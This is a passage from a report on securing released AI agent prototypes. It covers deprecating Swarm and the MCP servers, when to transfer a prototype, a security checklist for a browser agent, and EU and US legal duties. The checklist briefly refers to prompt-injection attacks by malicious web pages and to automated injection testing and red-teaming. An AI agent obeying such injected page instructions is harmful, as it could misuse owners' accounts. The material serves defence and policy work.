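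Some people took Swarm seriously even though it was an experiment. By May 2025, it had 19,741 stars and 2,100 forks on GitHub. The data company Databricks documented how to record Swarm agents' activity with its monitoring tools, although developers could have used those records in experiments as well as in production.

OpenAI handled the move from Swarm to the Agents SDK well in most respects. In a notice at the top of Swarm's front page, it called the SDK a "production-ready evolution of Swarm", promised to maintain the SDK, and recommended that all production users switch to it. At least one company that had built on Swarm passed the advice on. Databricks' *Tracing OpenAI Swarm* now marks the integration as deprecated and suggests that readers consider the Agents SDK.

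However, the new notice replaced the old warning against production use, and the command for installing Swarm remained just below it. That command fetches the code straight from GitHub, so someone who copies it from a tutorial may never see the notice. OpenAI also couldn't update the forks, and at least one still opens with the original warning, which doesn't mention the Agents SDK.

Labs can leave users without a clear replacement when they archive a prototype, as happened with most of the archived Model Context Protocol (MCP) reference servers. The front page of the MCP repository names a replacement or new maintainer for only two of the thirteen, Brave Search and Slack. The archive's notice, reproduced in Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search*, directs people who want a maintained server back to that page. In April 2026, the page's sample settings still installed two of the archived servers, Postgres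 and GitHub.

A lab can avoid this by retiring code in the following order:

1. Fix the known flaws and publish the result wherever people install the software, as well as in the repository.
2. Mark the package as deprecated, so that installers and scanners can warn users.
3. Name a maintained successor and explain how to move to it. If there is none, explain what users should do instead, such as connecting with a read-only account.
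4. Remove the old software from sample settings and tutorials that the lab controls.
5. Archive the repository.

Archiving comes last because it makes the repository read-only, and a team that has archived its code has usually moved on to other work. The procedure might take a few days for a small package. Its main weakness is that users can ignore a notice. The lab could force users to act by deleting the package, but this would break working systems without warning, and their owners might restore an old copy that still had the flaw.

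### When to hand a prototype over

If many people still use a prototype and no successor exists, the lab may have to give it permanent maintainers, such as a product team inside the company or staff at a foundation. Kalu and colleagues found that research projects run by communities or foundations scored better on security practices than those run by individuals. But foundations tend to accept projects that are already well organised, so moving to a foundation may not have caused the difference.

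When a prototype changes hands, paying people to maintain it seems to matter more than who the new owner is. OpenClaw's foundation has staff whose job is to fix flaws, but after Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation, it was unclear who maintained the reference servers. Ray also joined a foundation, but more than a year later its login was still not on by default everywhere.

Download counts are a convenient trigger for a transfer because anyone can check them. No research supports a particular number, but 5,000 downloads a week for a month would be a reasonable starting point. The Postgres server was far above that threshold when Datadog published its findings. An early version of AutoGen Studio averaged at least 7,000 downloads a week in the first months of 2024, so Microsoft would have had to consider a transfer before the official launch.

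However, a download count would have missed Swarm, because OpenAI's installation command took it directly from GitHub rather than from PyPI. The kind of use is often a better signal. A lab should reconsider a prototype's status, whatever the numbers, when any of these things happens:

- A hosting company offers to install it on a public server with one click.
- Another company documents an integration for its own customers.
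- Someone reports using it with customer data, payments or health records.
- One of the lab's own products starts to depend on it.

When a prototype reaches a threshold, the lab should decide what to do with it within a month or so, since a prototype can become famous in weeks, as OpenClaw did. The lab doesn't have to transfer it to a product team, which would have little time for anything else if it adopted every sudden success. The lab might instead retire the prototype or remove the feature that makes it dangerous. Someone with the authority to assign staff should make the decision, because the researchers who built it may have moved on to their next paper.

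### A worked release: a browser agent published with a paper

Suppose three researchers at an AI lab are about to publish a paper on a browser agent. If a user asks it to find the cheapest train to Leeds next Friday, the agent controls a browser to look up fares and writes short Python programs to compare them. The user gives it tasks and watches its progress on a control page at localhost.

The researchers tested the agent on self-hosted copies of forty websites. They also added an option to use the owner's normal browser profile, so that the agent could buy a ticket while signed in to the owner's account, as it did in a video.

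They could use the following list before release. The times are rough estimates for people who already know the code.

| Check | Time | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| State how the agent was tested and which accounts not to connect; add an address for security reports | 1 hour | Users who assume too much |
| Search the code and its history for access keys | 1 hour | Leaked credentials |
| Start every session with an empty browser profile | 1 hour | Malicious pages that use the owner's logins |
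| Listen only on localhost, then try to connect from another computer | 1 hour | Strangers on the same network |
| Require a random token on every path, then test each path without it | 1 day | Web pages that send commands to the control page |
| Run an automated test for prompt injection | 1–2 days | Common malicious instructions |
| Put the browser and the Python programs in a container | 2–3 days | Damage to the owner's files |
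| Ask outsiders to attack the agent | 2–4 weeks | Mistakes the authors didn't think of |
| Build and test approvals for actions in signed-in accounts | Several weeks | Unwanted purchases and messages |

Existing templates and tools reduce the work that some of the short checks require. Google's *Security Guides* include templates for handling vulnerability reports, which the researchers could adapt. The address for receiving reports should belong to the lab, because one of the researchers is an intern who leaves in September. For the automated test, the researchers could use Microsoft's PyRIT, an open-source tool that attempts prompt injection and checks for leaks of sensitive data. Microsoft recommends running it on prototypes before they browse the open web.

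Setting up the container takes more care. If the control page is in the same container as the browser, a malicious page can try to reach it, much as in AutoJack. The researchers should keep the control page outside the container and block the container from connecting to it. They should also test the block with a page that tries to connect, since a network rule that looks right may not work as they expect.

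The two longest checks are necessary mainly because of the option to use the owner's normal profile, which lets the agent spend the owner's money while it reads strangers' pages. The researchers ran the experiments on copied sites, so the paper's results don't depend on this option. They could leave it out and publish after a little over a week of work. A determined user could add it back, but would know that the researchers had not tested it. If the researchers want to keep the option, they should wait for the outside test and build the approvals.

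Six months later, the agent has 1,500 downloads a week, well below the threshold. Then a hosting company offers a ready-made version on a public server. The localhost setting no longer protects users of that version, so the token is their main defence. The lab should now decide whether to assign engineers to the project, ask the hosting company to add its own login, or retire the code and point users to a maintained browser agent.

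### Would this burden open research?

Researchers might respond to heavier duties by releasing less code, which would be a serious loss because other people need the code to check a paper's results and build on them. The scientific software teams that Trusted CI interviewed already had little money for security, and several said they had too few people. A university group also doesn't have a large company's security staff.

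There seems to be no direct evidence of how many releases a security review would prevent. Google reviews the code from its papers and still publishes it, but that review is mostly legal. A few hours of extra checks would probably not deter many researchers, but a compulsory test lasting several weeks might. That is a good reason to reserve the long test for agents that both read text from strangers and have access to real accounts, and to let researchers avoid it by removing one of those features.

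Adopters are best placed to judge what they connect to a prototype, but its developers are much better placed to know which paths lack a login. The browser agent's developers can't know whether a user will connect it to an empty test account or to a company's bank. Adopters, however, can't make a good decision if the software behaves differently from its documentation, as AutoGen Studio's login did. Some companies may not even know that they have adopted a prototype. Microsoft warns that its software inventory may not list Python packages that employees installed with the standard tool.

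Some people also worry that a hardened prototype will look ready for production and invite riskier use. Anyscale made this argument against adding a login to Ray. It is hard to test, but the existing cases give it little support, because people put Ray, Langflow and the Postgres server to real use without waiting for them to look secure. The worry is more convincing when developers don't disclose that a protection is incomplete. If the browser agent's token protects one user on one computer, the instructions should also state that it doesn't separate users on a shared server.

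## What the law and public bodies require

Most precautions a lab can take before releasing a prototype are voluntary. Some will become compulsory for software supplied commercially in the European Union on 11 December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply. Suppliers will have to assess the risks of their software, ship it with secure default settings, protect it from unauthorised access, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. A tool like Ray, which for years ran commands for anyone who could connect to it, would have trouble meeting these requirements if the act applied to it.

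### When free software counts as commercial

The act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers software supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". This can include software that costs nothing. A supplier may be acting commercially if it uses the software to sell another service, or if it requires personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

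The act is more lenient towards free and open-source software, which must have public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The supplier has the full set of duties only if it makes money from the software. It doesn't matter who paid for the development, so a research grant or a company's gift doesn't make a project commercial. Software licensed only for research use doesn't qualify, though a university that gave it away with no commercial purpose would probably still be outside the act.

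The recitals of the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the explanatory passages before its binding articles, list technical support sold at a profit and donations above cost as possible signs of commercial activity. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance is more lenient on both points. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance treats neither a donation link nor the option to buy support separately as enough to establish commercial activity. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could take the stricter view.

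The act also applies mainly to software that users install or run themselves. Orrick explains that software running only on the supplier's servers usually falls outside it. The agent-building playground that IBM tested would therefore probably be exempt, although a separate EU directive covers many cloud providers.

### Lighter duties for stewards

An organisation that doesn't sell a piece of free software, but systematically supports it and keeps the project viable, is an "open-source software steward" if the software is intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. To the extent that it takes part in development, it must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It doesn't have to guarantee secure defaults or five years of fixes, and the authorities can't fine it.

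OpenClaw's foundation would probably be a steward, since it employs engineers to maintain software that companies such as Tencent offer to customers. The act would have placed no duties on Steinberger when he released OpenClaw as a free weekend project, or in the weeks when it spread fastest, because he wasn't selling it and only organisations can be stewards.

### Unfinished software and research previews

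Under Article 4(3) of the act, EU countries may not block unfinished software that doesn't meet the requirements if the supplier offers it only for the limited period needed for testing. A visible notice must state that the software does not comply with the act and will be available only for testing. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council add that suppliers should assess the risks first and meet the security requirements as far as possible.

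Microsoft's label on AutoGen Studio would not have satisfied these conditions. It didn't mention compliance, it stayed in place for two years, and the same documentation explained how to deploy the tool. But Microsoft would need the exception only if it supplied Studio commercially.

The exception matters more for research previews that labs sell to paying customers. Anthropic's Chrome extension was a preview for a year and was open to every paid plan for the last eight months. It is unclear whether such a release would count as testing for a limited period. From December 2027, a product's known weaknesses will not be enough to justify a long preview under the exception.

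### Reporting duties since September 2026

One part of the act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable:

- Within 24 hours of learning of the attack or incident, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
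- Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification with an initial assessment.
- For a vulnerability, it sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For an incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

These duties also cover products already on the market before December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026). Both starting dates were unchanged in the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026). The reporting procedure may still change. Under a proposal described in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, companies would send the incident reports required by several EU laws to a single entry point. Governments were still negotiating the proposal's cybersecurity provisions in June 2026, according to a Council of the EU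 agenda.

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that an attacker can exploit, and makes no exception for weaknesses the supplier considers intentional. If the reporting rules had applied in 2024, a manufacturer would probably have had to report the first ShadowRay attacks despite Anyscale's argument that Ray was meant for closed networks.

A manufacturer has to tell both the authorities and affected users about an exploited flaw, but a steward has to tell users only when a severe incident, such as a hijacked code repository, affects the systems it provides for development. Because IBM's staff work on Langflow's code, IBM would probably have to report a newly exploited flaw in it to the authorities whether it counts as the manufacturer or the steward. Its legal duty to warn users could depend on which it is.

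### A university's agent code

Suppose a university group publishes an agent's code alongside a paper, under an open licence. The group charges nothing and doesn't use the code to sell anything, so the university isn't a manufacturer. It isn't a steward either if the researchers leave the code online and move on to other work.

The group's legal position is less certain if it maintains the agent for years and companies build it into their products. According to a recital, software can count as intended for commercial use if such companies regularly contribute code or money. A university that employs maintainers for a popular agent framework might therefore be a steward. It would then have to write a security policy and report known attacks, a much smaller burden than a manufacturer's.

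The university also wouldn't become a distributor just by putting the code on a public repository. The repository's owner wouldn't either, because hosting alone doesn't count as supplying software commercially.

### A company's free prototype that feeds a paid service

If a company lab releases a free prototype that works only with the company's own paid models, the company is probably using the prototype to sell another service and so has a manufacturer's full duties. If the prototype works equally well with any model and the company separately sells an extended version, the guidance treats the company as a steward of the free version.

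Many prototypes fall between these cases. Microsoft's launch post for AutoGen Studio described hosting agents on Azure, but users could run them elsewhere. Anthropic's reference servers made Claude Desktop more useful, but other applications could use them too. It is hard to say how much a free tool has to help a paid one before the supplier is making money from it.

Fermigier (2026) points out in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the act's translations add to the uncertainty. In English, a steward is an organisation "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that also sells software. In French, it is an organisation other than *the* manufacturer, which would only stop a company from being both manufacturer and steward of the same product. The Commission's guidance is more permissive than either, and lets a company be the manufacturer of a product's paid edition and the steward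 of its free one. All 24 language versions have equal legal force, and the Commission can revise its guidance.

If a court preferred the English wording, a company that sells software couldn't be a steward. The company might then have no duties for the free edition, or the court might treat it as the manufacturer. A careful lab would plan to be treated as the manufacturer if its free and paid editions share most of their code.

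Suppliers also lack detailed instructions. In September 2026, Fermigier reported that the EU had not yet published any of the harmonised standards that companies can follow to show that they comply.

### A business that deploys either one

The act regulates supply, so a company that installs an agent for its own staff generally has no duties under it. The colleague who moved the support agent to a shared server would not have broken this law, but his company would still have to protect its customers' data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

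A company that builds the prototype into software it sells becomes a manufacturer and must exercise due diligence over the free components as well as its own code. The European Parliament and Council suggest checking whether a component receives regular security updates and appears in vulnerability databases, or testing it further. The abandoned reference Postgres server would fail the check for regular updates. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell whoever maintains it, fix the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it has written.

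The act's most useful rule for prototypes in production is that the company profiting from the software must harden it, even if the original authors have left. The rule doesn't cover internal tools, and most online services built on a prototype are outside the act.

### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, explicitly including software. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer may also be liable if it fails to provide a necessary security update.

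The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the university in the example would not be liable. If a company builds the university's code into a commercial product, the company can be liable for defects in that code. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive covers software that customers use over the internet.

It would still help few victims of the attacks described in earlier sections. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they don't use for work. Someone whose family photographs were deleted by a commercially supplied agent might have a claim, but a business that lost its customer database would not, nor would a person who lost only stolen money. Those without a claim would have to rely on contracts, national negligence law or, for leaked personal data, the GDPR.

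### The AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This second exemption more easily covers a browser agent that researchers try on copied websites than one that members of the public use to buy train tickets.

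A separate exemption covers AI systems released under open-source licences. It doesn't apply to prohibited uses, high-risk systems, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. A company could therefore lose the exemption by using a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The company may also take on the duties of the system's provider because it changed the agent's purpose, even though somebody else wrote the code.

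The EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system also satisfies those requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements and its supplier documents this. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, partly to delay the main duties for high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert lists a new provision on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act that has applied since 2 August.

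### What US agencies ask for

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act. In its Secure Software Development Framework, the standards institute NIST recommends that developers plan for security, protect their code from tampering, build and test software securely, and respond to vulnerabilities. It specifically recommends secure default settings. In 2024, NIST added a version for generative AI, which includes advice on protecting training data and model weights.

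The framework is voluntary unless a customer requires it. In 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to get statements from their software suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed parts of it. In January 2026, the office withdrew the general requirement and let agencies decide what to ask for. Even under the old rule, agencies didn't need a statement for open-source software they downloaded directly for free, so the person who wrote a prototype would rarely have had to sign one.

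NIST's work on agents is newer. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents against threats such as prompt injection, and in February it started an initiative on agent standards. NIST also published a concept paper on how organisations could give each agent its own identity and control what it can do. Such controls would have helped with the invoice agent, which ran with all of its author's permissions. These documents asked for comments and imposed no duties.

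The deadlines in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue bind only federal civilian agencies, including for systems that contractors run on their behalf. When CISA listed the browser flaw in Ray, it set no deadline for Anyscale or the private companies that use Ray. Many companies consult the catalogue anyway, so a listing can speed up repairs that the law doesn't require.

### Official advice on adopting agents

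An organisation that follows the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance and deploys its agents in phases has to decide when a demonstration can be given real data, which the support department never did.

Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's access before deployment, making specific people accountable for it, and requiring human approval at important points. An adopter can do all this without help from the prototype's authors, but it can't easily find a hidden flaw such as the gap in AutoGen Studio's login.

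Both documents are written for cases where someone in the organisation knows it is adopting an agent. They are less helpful when an employee installs an agent without permission or when one comes bundled with other software.

### Does a "not for production" notice change who is responsible?

Usually not, because most of these duties depend on who supplies or uses the software and for what.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Effect of the notice |
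|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial suppliers, with lighter duties for stewards | Helps only if it meets the conditions for unfinished software |
| Product Liability Directive | Commercial manufacturers | May affect how safe people can expect the product to be, but can't exclude liability |
| AI Act | Providers and users of regulated systems | None if the system is put to a regulated use |
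| NIST's framework | Suppliers whose customers require it | None, unless the customer agrees |
| CISA's deadlines | Federal civilian agencies | None |

A notice can help define the supplier's intended use of the software. But under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer's risk assessment must also consider "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes likely uses the supplier didn't intend. A company that publishes instructions for hosting its prototype in the cloud would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee production use, especially if users often asked about adding a login, as they did with Microsoft's AutoGen Studio.

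Open-source licences normally contain a broader disclaimer that the software comes "as is" and without warranty. This can protect an author from a contract claim by a business that downloaded the code, though national laws limit such clauses. The disclaimer doesn't bind an injured person claiming under the Product Liability Directive, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

A notice that software is unfit for production makes little difference to the author of a free, non-commercial prototype under these EU rules, because the author has few duties anyway. It may matter more to whoever adopts the prototype. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with appropriate security. A company that connected customer records to software with such a notice would struggle to persuade a regulator that its security was appropriate, unless it could show which protections it had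 added.
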